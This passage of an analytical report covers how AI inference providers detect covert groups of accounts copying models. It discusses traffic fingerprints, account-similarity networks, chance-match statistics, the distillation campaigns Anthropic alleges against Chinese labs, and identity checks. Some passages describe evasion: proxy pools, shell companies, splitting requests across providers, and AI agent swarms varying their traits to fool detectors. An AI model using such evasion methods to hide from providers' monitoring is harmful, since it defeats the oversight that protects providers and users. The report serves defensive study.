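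The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. On the test data, the traffic-only method raised no false alarms, while AegisMCP raised about one every 14 hours, so the traffic-only limit was probably stricter than necessary. The labels are another weakness, because the researchers assigned some of them using rules such as "a new server followed by a call to it", a pattern the detector also looks for.

On a mini-PC with an Intel N150, a small four-core processor, the detector usually scored a ten-second window in under a millisecond, and the machine drew about 23 watts during the test. An edge site could easily run the detector, but it would need more than the ten-field record, which doesn't show where the data went.

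#### Training or inference?

Fingerprints can also be used to check whether a site that claims to run only inference is also training models. Oyaniyi and colleagues separated the two without error. They also studied federated learning, in which devices train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes, and split it into four phases: downloading the model, training it, evaluating it and uploading the result. Their classifier identified the phase correctly 95.9 percent of the time. It mostly confused downloading with evaluating, which produce similar traffic.

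The perfect score probably overstates how easy the task is. The training runs used an image-classification model and a model of human movement, while the inference runs used a program that finds objects in pictures. The classifier being tested may have learned to distinguish these programs rather than training from inference in general. A site that trained on a single machine would also produce little of the network traffic that identified the training runs.

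### Why a fingerprint isn't an identity

Many programs share a fingerprint because they use the same software library to open encrypted connections. Anderson and McGrew measured this in *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (2020) by matching network records at Cisco with logs from employees' computers that named the program behind each connection. The full data set covered more than 13 billion connections from over 70,000 computers. For the 100 most common ClientHello fingerprints in May 2020, the median number of matching program names was 24.5.

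This makes blocklists of "bad" fingerprints risky. Anderson and McGrew checked 68 JA3 fingerprints that a public list associated with malware, and 59 of them were more strongly associated with harmless software, such as Internet Explorer or Python. Twelve of them each caused at least a million false alarms at one site in ten days.

To decide between programs with the same fingerprint, the researchers added the connection's destination: the internet address, the port number and the server name. For each candidate program $z$, they calculated

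$$\text{score}(z) = \log P(z) + \sum_i w_i \log P(f_i \mid z)$$

where $P(z)$ is the program's share of past connections with that fingerprint, $P(f_i \mid z)$ is how often the program goes with destination feature $f_i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. The program with the highest score wins. The server name had a weight of 0.97 and the address 0.53, while the port had almost none because nearly all connections used the same one.

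As a simplified example without weights, suppose a browser makes 90 percent of the connections with a certain fingerprint and a mail program makes the other 10 percent. One percent of the browser's connections go to the company's mail server, compared with 80 percent of the mail program's. For a new connection with that fingerprint to that server, the browser scores 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the mail program scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the mail program is about nine times as likely to have made it.

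Adding the destination raised the F1 score for identifying families of related programs from 0.895 to 0.994. The score was already high without the destination, even though many programs share each fingerprint, because one program often accounts for most of a fingerprint's connections and guessing that program is usually right. Guessing the most common program fails for rare programs. It found only 6.8 percent of malware connections, mostly because malware tends to use the encryption library built into Windows. With the destination, the researchers found 88.7 percent, and 99.9 percent of the connections they flagged were malware.

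An inference operator can't use the destination to tell candidate programs apart, because the destination is always the operator itself. The operator might use the requested model, token counts or tool calls instead, but Anderson and McGrew's results don't show how well these would work. Without a good substitute, the operator has the same problem as the method that missed most of the malware, since a covert group that uses a popular library looks like all the library's honest users.

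Even a correct match identifies software, not a person. Five thousand employees with identical laptops may share one fingerprint, and one person with a phone and a laptop has at least two. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues leave user identification out of their survey because it depends on human behaviour, which is a separate subject from device behaviour. Users can be identified with enough data. Kang and colleagues cite research that used browsing habits and browser traits to recognise people among 100,000 users, with an F1 score of 0.869. An inference provider sees only how people use its own service, so it has much less data to work with.

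### Fingerprints of the hardware

Telling apart two machines of the same model requires finding small manufacturing differences. *Device behavioural blueprint (DB2)* (Selvam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) looks for them by comparing a computer's processor clock with its separate real-time clock. A processor running at 1.8 billion cycles per second should complete 216 billion cycles in a two-minute measurement. If one clock runs ten parts per million fast relative to the other, the count will be off by about 2 million cycles. DB2 combines this difference with the temperature and counts of instructions and of failed lookups in the processor's fast memory.

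The researchers tested nine Raspberry Pis over ten restarts. They trained the system on the first six restarts, adjusted it on the next two and tested it on the last two. DB2 identified the right device with an F1 score of 0.957. In a separate test, it rejected 99 percent of the measurements from a device it had never seen, but also about 8 percent of those from known devices.

This could help a company check that the machine at a remote site is still the one it installed, and not a copy using the same passwords. It is much less useful against a suspicious client, because DB2 needs its own software on the device, with privileged access to the processor, and the owner must not be able to tamper with that software. The tests also ran at a fixed processor speed with a core reserved for the measurement, and few customers would accept those conditions on their own machines.

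### New software, new sites and later dates

Most of these experiments tested a classifier on the same software it had learned from, and often on the same machines. Anderson and McGrew went further, building their profiles from malware samples and one site's traffic in May 2020, then testing them on traffic from the first ten days of June.

| Test | F1 for families of programs |
|---|---|
| Same site, following month | 0.994 |
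| Another site of the same company | 0.986 |
| Same site, only fingerprints missing from the profiles | 0.902 |
| Other site, only fingerprints missing from the profiles | 0.790 |

When a connection's fingerprint was unknown, the system used the known one that needed the fewest ClientHello items added, removed or changed to match it. With fresh profiles, this happened in only 8,781 of 279 million connections at the main site. But the company's network produced 10 to 20 new fingerprints a day. With profiles from July 2019, some 33 million of the June connections, or about 12 percent, had no exact match. Data more than a month old didn't improve the results.

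The computers in the study were almost all Windows and Mac desktops and laptops, with no phones or smart-home devices. The second site belonged to the same company, so the small drop in performance there is little evidence of how well the profiles would work for unrelated users on the internet.

There is less evidence for AI agents. Zhan and colleagues report only a modest decline when they left some combinations of tool and provider out of the training data. Kang and colleagues didn't test MARK on later dates or new versions, and they expect its performance to fall as agents change. In ANT, the training and test runs came from the same 20 tasks and five combinations of agent and model, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on a new agent.

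An inference provider would therefore have to update its profiles constantly, perhaps every month, and would have trouble getting the labels it needs. Cisco could look up which program had opened a connection because it monitored its employees' computers, but the hypothetical provider has no such access to 10 million customers' machines. It could run popular programs and agents itself and record their fingerprints, but this would miss a covert group's private software. The provider could still notice that several accounts share an unfamiliar fingerprint, even if it couldn't name the program.

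## Detecting coordination across accounts

Several accounts with the same unfamiliar fingerprint may belong to one owner, or to strangers who happen to use the same obscure program. Analysts judge which is more likely by comparing the accounts' behaviour over days or weeks and estimating how often unrelated accounts would match so closely.

### Why no single account stands out

A large covert group can consist of accounts that each send very few requests. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, about a third of the invented provider's average of 17. A campaign that Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi averaged about 13. A daily request limit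 low enough to stop either campaign would also have blocked the invented provider's average customer. Alibaba's alleged campaign sent far more per account, with nearly 3 million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts at its peak, or roughly 860 each.

Single prompts are little help in detecting a copying campaign, because its signal builds up only over many requests, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains. Even with many requests, an alarm based on content identifies only the accounts whose questions gave them away, usually a minority of the group according to *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). Analysts have to find the rest through their links to those accounts. Yet most deployed defences against copying still examine one account at a time, as *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model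 Extraction* (2026) notes.

The alternative assumes that legitimate users show some individuality in what they do. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a study of online deception, states this explicitly. Under this assumption, a group of accounts that lacks individuality is suspect, even if every account behaves normally.

### Building a similarity network

Fraud investigators were already looking for accounts that act in lockstep by 2010. The general form of the method comes from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, who showed that several earlier detectors were special cases of one procedure. Adapted to the invented provider's log, it has six steps:

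1. Choose the traces, meaning the traits that members of a group would probably share. These could be the times of their requests, the models they use or the networks they connect from.
2. Drop accounts with too little activity. Two accounts that each sent one request, in the same ten minutes, would otherwise look identical.
3. Represent each account as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every possible trace.
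4. Calculate the similarity of each pair of vectors.
5. Discard the links that chance or popularity could explain.
6. Treat the remaining links as a network and find the clusters in it. The simplest rule puts two accounts in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them.

At the third step, analysts usually give rare traces more weight. A common formula, known as TF-IDF, is

$$w_{a,f} = n_{a,f} \times \ln\frac{N}{N_f}$$

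where $n_{a,f}$ is how often account $a$ shows trace $f$, $N$ is the number of accounts and $N_f$ is the number that show the trace at all. If a million of the provider's 10 million accounts are active during ten minutes at 9 a.m., each occurrence has a weight of ln(10), or 2.3. If only 10,000 are active at 4 a.m., the weight is 6.9, so two accounts that meet at 4 a.m. look more alike than two that meet at 9.

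The fourth step often uses cosine similarity, which is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts with the same traces in the same proportions:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_f w_{a,f}\,w_{b,f}}{\sqrt{\sum_f w_{a,f}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_f w_{b,f}^2}}$$

Without weights, two accounts that are each active in 20 time windows and share 8 of them score 8/20, or 0.4. Another common measure, the Jaccard coefficient, divides the number of shared windows by the number that either account used, which gives 8/32, or 0.25.

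Pacheco and colleagues tried the method on Twitter in five settings:

| Trace | Links kept | What the clusters contained |
|---|---|---|
| Account names that passed from one account to another | All | 7,879 accounts, including 722 that shared 181 names |
| Images about the Hong Kong protests | Strongest 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
| Hashtags used in the same order on the same day, around the 2018 US midterm elections | All | 1,809 accounts |
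| Retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria | Strongest 0.5% | Two opposed groups |
| Times of posts about cryptocurrencies | Strongest 0.5% | Groups inflating coin prices, along with spam and advertising |

The last setting is closest to an inference log because it used only timestamps. The researchers divided time into 30-minute windows and dropped accounts with fewer than eight posts. Even so, when they checked the flagged accounts by hand, many seemed to be coordinated but had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, so timing can show that accounts act together without showing what they are doing.

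In two of the three settings where the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans on a bot detector, so a search for automation would have missed them. The largest hashtag cluster on one day, with 404 accounts, came from an app that posted messages in favour of gun control on its users' behalf. Deciding whether such a group is deceptive requires a separate judgement that the method couldn't make. Checking flagged accounts by hand shows how many were coordinated, but not how many coordinated accounts the search missed.

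### Accounts run by language models

These tests predate campaigns run by capable language models, and later work suggests that some of the traces have become weaker. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulated version of crisis discussions on the messaging service Telegram, cites an experiment called BotSim in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated botnet run by language models. Identical wording is now an especially poor trace, because a model can easily paraphrase or translate a message. Comparing the meaning of messages might restore some of the ability to link accounts, and *TeleTwin* was built partly to measure how much. That comparison isn't possible with a log that contains only metadata.

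*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents reproduce coordination patterns similar to those of real campaigns, even when no human directly controls them. This is encouraging for detection but complicates enforcement, because a cluster of agents may share a pattern that nobody planned.

*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for shared control among 27,270 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. It used four signals: identical posts under different names, activity in the same ten-minute windows, names that differ only in a number at the end, and agents replying to themselves. How common coordination appears depends on how many signals are required, since 3,734 agents (13.7 percent) showed at least one but only 20 showed three or more. Self-replies are weak evidence because the agent may just be badly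 programmed, whereas a family of seven agents with matching names and several other signals probably has one operator.

### How many links chance produces

A large provider has so many pairs of accounts that even extraordinary coincidences happen regularly. Suppose the invented provider divides a week into about 1,000 ten-minute windows, and each of its 10 million accounts is active in 20 of them, chosen at random. Two accounts will share 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 windows on average. The probability that they share exactly $k$ is

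$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{980}{20-k}}{\binom{1000}{20}}$$

where $\binom{20}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ windows out of 20. Adding up the probabilities for 8 or more gives about $5.8 \times 10^{-10}$, or nearly 6 in 10 billion. An analyst who examined only two accounts and found 8 shared windows would have good reason to suspect a connection.

But 10 million accounts form

$$\frac{10^7 \times (10^7 - 1)}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{13}$$

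pairs, or 50 trillion. About 29,000 of these pairs would share 8 or more windows by chance.

The provider can require 10 shared windows instead of 8, which would leave only about 6 chance pairs. It can also look at the size of the clusters. The 29,000 chance links at the 8-window threshold would be scattered across the whole customer base and would form a chain of three accounts only about 170 times. If the 1,000 secretly controlled accounts all followed one schedule, they would form a single cluster of 499,500 linked pairs, which would be easy to detect.

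### Shared hours and other common causes

The calculation assumes that accounts choose their windows independently, and real customers don't. They sleep at night, start work at similar times and take lunch at noon. Suppose that all 10 million accounts are active only during the same working hours, which cover 250 of the 1,000 windows. The expected overlap rises from 0.4 windows to 1.6, and the number of chance pairs rises much faster:

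| Windows shared | Chance pairs, any time of the week | Chance pairs, same working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 29,000 | 1.4 billion |
| 9 or more | 475 | 97 million |
| 10 or more | 6 | 5.3 million |
| 11 or more | 0.05 | 210,000 |

With a limit of 8, each account would now have about 270 chance links. These would connect almost the entire customer base into one cluster, with the hidden group inside it. To get below one chance pair, the provider would have to require 15 shared windows out of 20.

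The figures in the right-hand column are exaggerated because real customers live in different time zones, but they show why the provider needs a realistic picture of uncoordinated traffic. Two of the Twitter studies kept the strongest 0.5 percent of links, which doesn't provide that picture because the rule keeps the same share of links whether or not any accounts are coordinated. In the first version of the example, it would keep about 80 billion links even if no accounts were coordinated.

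Pacheco and colleagues suggest a better test but leave it for future work. Analysts would repeatedly shuffle the log at random and rerun the search each time. The shuffle could preserve how many windows each account used and how many accounts were active in each window, which would keep the morning rush but remove any deliberate matching. If the real log contained 80,000 strong links and the shuffled logs averaged 75,000, ordinary activity could explain most of the links. An average of 500 would give the provider reason to investigate.

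The shuffle corrects only for patterns that it preserves. Customers in Japan and Brazil are active at different hours, so analysts would have to shuffle within regions. They would still find students who all log in the night before an assignment is due, because the deadline creates a real connection that no shuffle can remove.

Combining different kinds of trace helps more. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 also uses the same rare version of a client program, requiring both traces would cut the 29,000 chance pairs to 29. This calculation is valid only if the traces are independent, and people in one office share working hours, a network and software. The best additional trace is therefore one with a different cause, such as a payment card, which strangers who keep the same hours rarely share. The card isn't among the ten fields in the log, so the provider would have to get it from its billing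 system.

Combining traces can also separate groups that look like one. When Pacheco and colleagues analysed shared links as well as retweets about the White Helmets, they found distinct clusters, which suggested independent campaigns.

### The copying campaigns against Claude

The fullest public account of coordination on an inference service is the one that Anthropic published in February 2026. The roughly 24,000 false accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a number that an ordinary customer of the invented provider would reach in about 40 days. Anthropic attributed the exchanges, more than 16 million in all, to three Chinese laboratories:

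| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of computers, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
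| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's public plans |

The coordinated timing of DeepSeek's traffic suggested that somebody was splitting one workload across many accounts. Metadata then led Anthropic to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of several types and used different routes to the model. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The model field in the ten-field log would record such a shift, but analysts would have to compare it with how quickly other customers switched.

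Repeated prompts, like the earlier data-analyst example, were another signal. For its attributions, Anthropic also compared network addresses and, in some cases, received confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors on their services.

Many of the accounts came from commercial proxy services, which resell access to models in places where the developers don't offer it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and carried unrelated customers' requests along with the copying traffic. A similarity search could correctly link those accounts to one operator, but that operator would be a reseller, and some of its customers might have no connection with any laboratory.

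Anthropic described its detection tools only in general terms. It published no estimate of how many campaign accounts it had missed or how many legitimate accounts its tools had flagged, and it didn't explain which signal first revealed each campaign. Its description is good evidence that coordination leaves usable traces at a large provider, but it doesn't show how reliably a provider would find the next campaign. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* cites later reports that classifiers now ban tens of thousands of copying accounts, often within two hours of their starting a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. The share of copying accounts that escape detection is still missing and is the hardest figure to obtain, because a provider can't count accounts it hasn't found.

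### Replies and later reports

The published rebuttals came mainly from the Chinese government and outside experts, not from the three laboratories. In September 2026, after US agencies repeated the allegations in a joint advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called them groundless and said that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). The argument that distillation is neutral doesn't really answer Anthropic, which also considers distillation legitimate in itself and objects to the false accounts.

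*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other critics saw little proof that Moonshot had copied its K3 model, and that some researchers pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Their objection is partly about copying, which account records can't settle. The records might show that a company collected a model's answers, but not how much those answers contributed to a later product.

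Anthropic made a further accusation in June, against Alibaba. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to US senators about 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the *Global Times* that the allegations reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article was published.

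By September, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including SenseTime, and put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. This period overlaps with the one covered by the June count, so the two totals can't be added. Either the campaign grew very quickly over the summer or the June count was incomplete.

Other US developers have reported similar activity, though in less detail. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, OpenAI and Google said in February that they had been targets, and Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI also blamed companies based in China. These reports make it less likely that Anthropic misread its logs. But the US companies compete with the laboratories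 they accuse, and they have an interest in how the US government responds.

### Grouping by network address

A small operator may not have the staff or data for a full similarity network. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP* (Hoetzlein, 2025) describes a simpler approach that needs only a web server's access log. Logrip first checks each internet address separately and blocks any that sends requests too fast, makes too many in a day, stays active for more than six hours a day, or returns for long periods on more than five days in a row. It then merges the records of neighbouring addresses, first in groups of 256 and then in groups of 65,536, and applies the same tests to each group as if it were one visitor.

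Hoetzlein tested the tool on 20 days of traffic to the Community Science Institute, a water-testing organisation in Ithaca, New York. The site provides regional data but had received over 150,000 page requests from around the world. The tests on single addresses would have cut the server's estimated workload by 54 percent. Merging addresses into blocks of 256 raised the reduction to 68 percent, and blocks of 65,536 raised it to 94 percent. Many of the crawlers had stayed within the limits on individual addresses and overloaded the server only in combination.

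The result shows how much traffic the tool blocked, but not how much of it was automated, because nobody knew which visitors were people. Hoetzlein compared the 94 percent with an earlier estimate that crawlers made up 80 to 95 percent of the traffic, but that estimate came from inspecting the same log.

Merging addresses can also make several people look like a machine. Logrip measures daily activity as the time between the first and last visit, minus the longest gap. If four people in one block each visit once, at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., the block's activity is 12 − 4 = 8 hours, which exceeds the six-hour limit. Such errors may be acceptable for a charity trying to keep its website running, but this measure would be a poor basis for accusing customers of concealed coordination.

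The invented provider could easily copy the first merger, because the network prefix in its log already covers 256 addresses. It would do better to use the prefix as one trace among several than to block whole prefixes. Address groups also reveal little when their connections are scattered, and Logrip couldn't block one short burst from addresses all over the internet.

### The argument from AI swarms

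Detectors of coordination look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, as in the work on Twitter networks that Schroeder and colleagues cite. More fundamentally, a swarm of AI agents can pursue one goal while each agent keeps its own identity, writes in its own style and posts at its own pace. If a group varies the traits that a detector compares, its members may be no more alike than unrelated accounts. Schroeder and colleagues also expect attackers to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements, which would make the group resemble a legitimate one.

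This forecast is about capable adversaries, but the campaigns that Anthropic found still shared timing, payment methods and metadata. The forecast also applies more directly to social media than to an inference log, because one program may write thousands of varied posts while calling the model in a regular way. It is not clear whether those calls are easier to group than the posts.

Schroeder and colleagues still see a use for detection. They describe a continuing arms race in which defenders aim to make attacks more complicated, more expensive and more likely to be discovered, rather than to prevent every attack. They also recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms before real ones appear.

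Anthropic's experience partly supports this reply. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. The ban destroyed paid accounts but didn't end the campaign. In another case, Anthropic says the Chinese laboratory Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model. Making a campaign harder or more expensive at one provider can therefore shift it to another, which may know nothing about it.

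### What a single site misses

The same difficulty arises within a single company's edge network. Suppose the 1,000 secretly controlled accounts are spread evenly over the provider's 100 sites, and each account always uses the same site. Each site then serves 10 of them, which form 45 pairs. If each site searched only its own log, all the sites together could examine 4,500 of the group's 499,500 pairs, less than 1 percent.

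If each account instead spreads its 17 daily requests over all the sites, any one site receives a request from it about every six days. A site would have to wait about 47 days to collect the eight actions that the cryptocurrency study required. Neither arrangement would hide the group from a search of the combined log if all sites use the same account codes and synchronised clocks. To combine the log, a provider that already keeps it would mostly need to send it to one place.

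A combined search might find more than one customer's campaign, because customers can share a proxy pool. Anthropic describes a case in which some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst with only a small sample might have attributed all the traffic to one company.

### Pooling signals between operators

A group can also divide its accounts among unrelated providers. NSA, CISA and FBI state that the Chinese companies spread their copying over several providers and platforms so that no single one could detect it. If 1,000 accounts are split equally among ten providers, each provider still has a cluster of 100 to find. A group of 20 split the same way would have only two accounts at each provider, and the provider could not distinguish that pair from the thousands of pairs that match by chance.

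Pooling would let analysts see all 20 accounts together, but it would also produce more chance matches. Ten providers with 10 million accounts each would have 100 million accounts and 5,000 trillion pairs, 100 times as many pairs as one provider. If accounts are active independently, as originally assumed, about 2.9 million pairs would share 8 or more windows by chance. Requiring at least 10 shared windows would reduce this to about 590, and requiring at least 11 would reduce it to about 6. The number of shared windows needed to link two accounts grows much more slowly than the number of pairs, so the statistics are not a serious obstacle to pooling if the traces are good.

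Providers could link accounts at different companies without knowing the customer's name if the accounts are active at the same unusual times, use the same rare software or connect from the same network. The companies would have to record these traces in the same way. Resellers and aggregators would also have to take part, because NSA, CISA and FBI point out that some of them remove their users' details before passing requests on. An AI company then sees only the reseller's traffic, much as a cloud company sees only the campus gateway.

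Anthropic already shares technical indicators, the traces that identify a known campaign, with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the White House plans to tell US AI companies about foreign copying attempts and help the companies coordinate. Sharing indicators is much less intrusive than pooling complete logs, but it works only after one company has recognised a campaign, so it wouldn't reveal the group of 20 that no company can recognise alone.

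For influence campaigns, Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. It would set common standards for evidence, use narrowly defined data to protect privacy, and combine technical signals with journalism and whistleblower reports. Regulators could act on its verified reports. It might be more credible than a group of AI companies judging their competitors, although it would depend on those companies for much of its data.

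Pooling can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a university's accounts and shares the indicators, nine others may suspend the same students. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation, even though all ten decisions came from one error. A shared record should therefore show whether each provider found the link in its own data or acted on another provider's warning. Schroeder and colleagues would also require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, with a process for handling false positives.

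## Telling legitimate coordination from concealed coordination

A group test might show a hypothetical provider that 300 accounts behave too similarly to be independent. The accounts could belong to a school, a hospital or a covert operation, and the similarity score could be the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, the provider has to find out who controls the accounts and whether they have hidden the connection between them.

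### Innocent groups that look coordinated

Many ordinary customers share the traits that a similarity search looks for:

| Source of the traffic | Why it resembles a covert group | What an honest group can often show |
|---|---|---|
| Homes behind one internet address | Same network prefix | Varied software, hours and tasks |
| A company's fleet of devices | Identical software and working hours | One bill and one company domain |
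| A reseller or shared application | One program and network for many strangers | A separate code for each end user |
| A classroom | Everyone starts the same task at once | A school domain and quiet holidays |
| Scheduled jobs | Requests at exact times | A named owner and a steady task |
| A volunteer campaign | Sudden bursts of similar prompts | A public appeal that explains the burst |
| A team of AI agents | Parallel work at all hours | One customer who acknowledges them all |

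Scheduled jobs can link unrelated customers. Programmers often set a job to run at midnight, and two companies that do this every night will share seven ten-minute windows a week. That is one short of the limit of eight in the earlier example, so one more shared window would link them.

Teams of AI agents are a newer source of confusion. According to a paper by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for other websites, agents run around the clock and act in parallel, while much of the web assumes that visitors have human limits (summarised in Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A customer who starts 50 agents on one research task could produce 50 streams of similar requests through the night, much as a copying operation would.

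Agents can also hide their users, because a website sees the intermediary instead, as Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains. Resellers create the same problem for an inference provider. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's partial remedy is a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets a website act against one abusive user of a shared agent without shutting out the others. The invented provider could ask resellers for similar codes. These would help with a proxy network that mixes copying with unrelated customers' requests, like the one Anthropic describes, but only if the reseller was honest, since a dishonest one could make up a new code for every request.

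Volunteer campaigns are harder to judge because their members do follow one plan. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that personal AI tools might help people take part in politics despite a language barrier or lack of time, if users disclose the tools and don't impersonate anyone. By that standard, it is legitimate for 300 supporters to write letters under their own names with the same app, but not for one person to write letters under 300 invented names, although the provider might see almost identical requests in both cases.

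### Many people behind one address

IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has only 4.3 billion addresses, so internet providers often use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). This puts hundreds or even thousands of customers behind one public address, usually without their knowledge. Cloudflare notes that if several residents of an apartment building visit the same website through one address, their requests can look like those of a bot.

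In 2025, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, measured how Cloudflare's customers treat such addresses. They first needed examples of known types:

- To find CGNAT addresses, they traced connections from more than 9,000 measurement devices and looked for an extra layer of translation between the home router and the internet. They also searched address records for terms such as "cgnat".
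- To find addresses of virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies, which people usually choose to use, they consulted public lists and subscribed to several services.

This produced more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly 900,000 that belonged to single subscribers. The researchers then used a 1 percent sample of Cloudflare's web requests to measure the variety of client software, connection behaviour, traffic volume and range of destinations over 24 hours, both for each address and for its block of 256 addresses. They trained a classifier on 70 percent of the examples and tested it on the rest, keeping each block entirely within one set. It was 98 percent accurate, and most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses misclassified as CGNAT.

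Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from CGNAT addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. More automated traffic doesn't seem to explain the difference. The median share of requests that Cloudflare labelled as automated was 4.8 percent for CGNAT addresses and 4.7 percent for the others, and the mean was lower for CGNAT, at 7 percent against 13.1 percent. The likelier explanation is that a limit meant for one user is too low for an address that many people share. The study didn't check whether each limit was justified, so the threefold difference isn't an error rate. The study also counts addresses rather than people, and one limit on a CGNAT address can affect hundreds of people.

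The burden falls mostly on poorer regions. North American and European organisations received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, which left fewer for countries that came online later. Giotsas and Fayed found heavy reliance on CGNAT in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, and South Asia also has many users per address. African addresses had the most kinds of client software behind them, which suggests that more people share each one.

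The invented provider could easily make the same mistake. If 300 of its customers share one address and each sends the average 17 requests a day, the address sends 5,100. A daily limit of 1,000 requests per address would cut these customers off after about a fifth of their normal use, while a household of four, with 68 requests, would stay well below it. The network prefix in the log is even less informative, because 256 such addresses would put 76,800 customers behind one prefix.

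The classifier worked because a busy crowd of strangers is also diverse. The provider could similarly check whether linked accounts differ in traits that weren't used to link them, such as model choice, tool calls and request length. This should clear many innocent groups, but it won't expose a covert group that varies those traits on purpose.

### Declared owners and verified customers

A declaration of common ownership is the simplest evidence of an honest group. An employer with 5,000 accounts could list them, and the provider could ask it to publish a code on its website to prove that it controls the domain. A covert group that made a declaration would have to either reveal its real owner or name a false one, whom the provider could check.

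Banks already make such checks under know-your-customer rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government extend them to companies that rent out AI chips. The duty would start at roughly the amount of compute used to train a leading model, such as GPT-4 at that time. A compute provider would then have to:

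- verify the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning people who hold at least 25 percent of a company or exercise substantial control over it
- ask what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it
- watch for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose
- report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government

Egan and Heim expressly leave inference out of their proposal, but two of its features could help find covert groups. Compute providers would have to detect a single entity posing as several customers, and they would look past a reseller to its customers. Egan and Heim also warn of evasion seen in banking. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, have also hampered enforcement. A covert group could likewise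 register accounts through shell companies or pay real people to lend their names.

As Ansari points out, identity checks suit large customers that sign up for long training jobs better than inference customers, whose programs send huge numbers of small requests. Privacy is also a bigger problem for inference, because records of individual queries reveal more about people than records of a training run. Checking all 10 million of the hypothetical provider's accounts at an assumed $2 each would cost $20 million and create a large store of identity documents, while checking only the 300 accounts in a suspicious cluster would cost $600. It therefore seems more reasonable to check accounts only after a group test flags them than to check everyone at registration, though this gives a covert group time to operate first.

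#### From the 2024 proposal to the 2026 licence condition

US know-your-customer policy for cloud computing dates from a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out that order and parts of the 2023 order on AI. The rule would have applied to US cloud companies and their foreign resellers, according to *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, an alert from the law firm Akin Gump. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), writes that these companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report transactions that could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The reporting duty covered training, not inference. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the rule as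 proposed but not enacted. The entry is based on a copy of the rule from March 2025.

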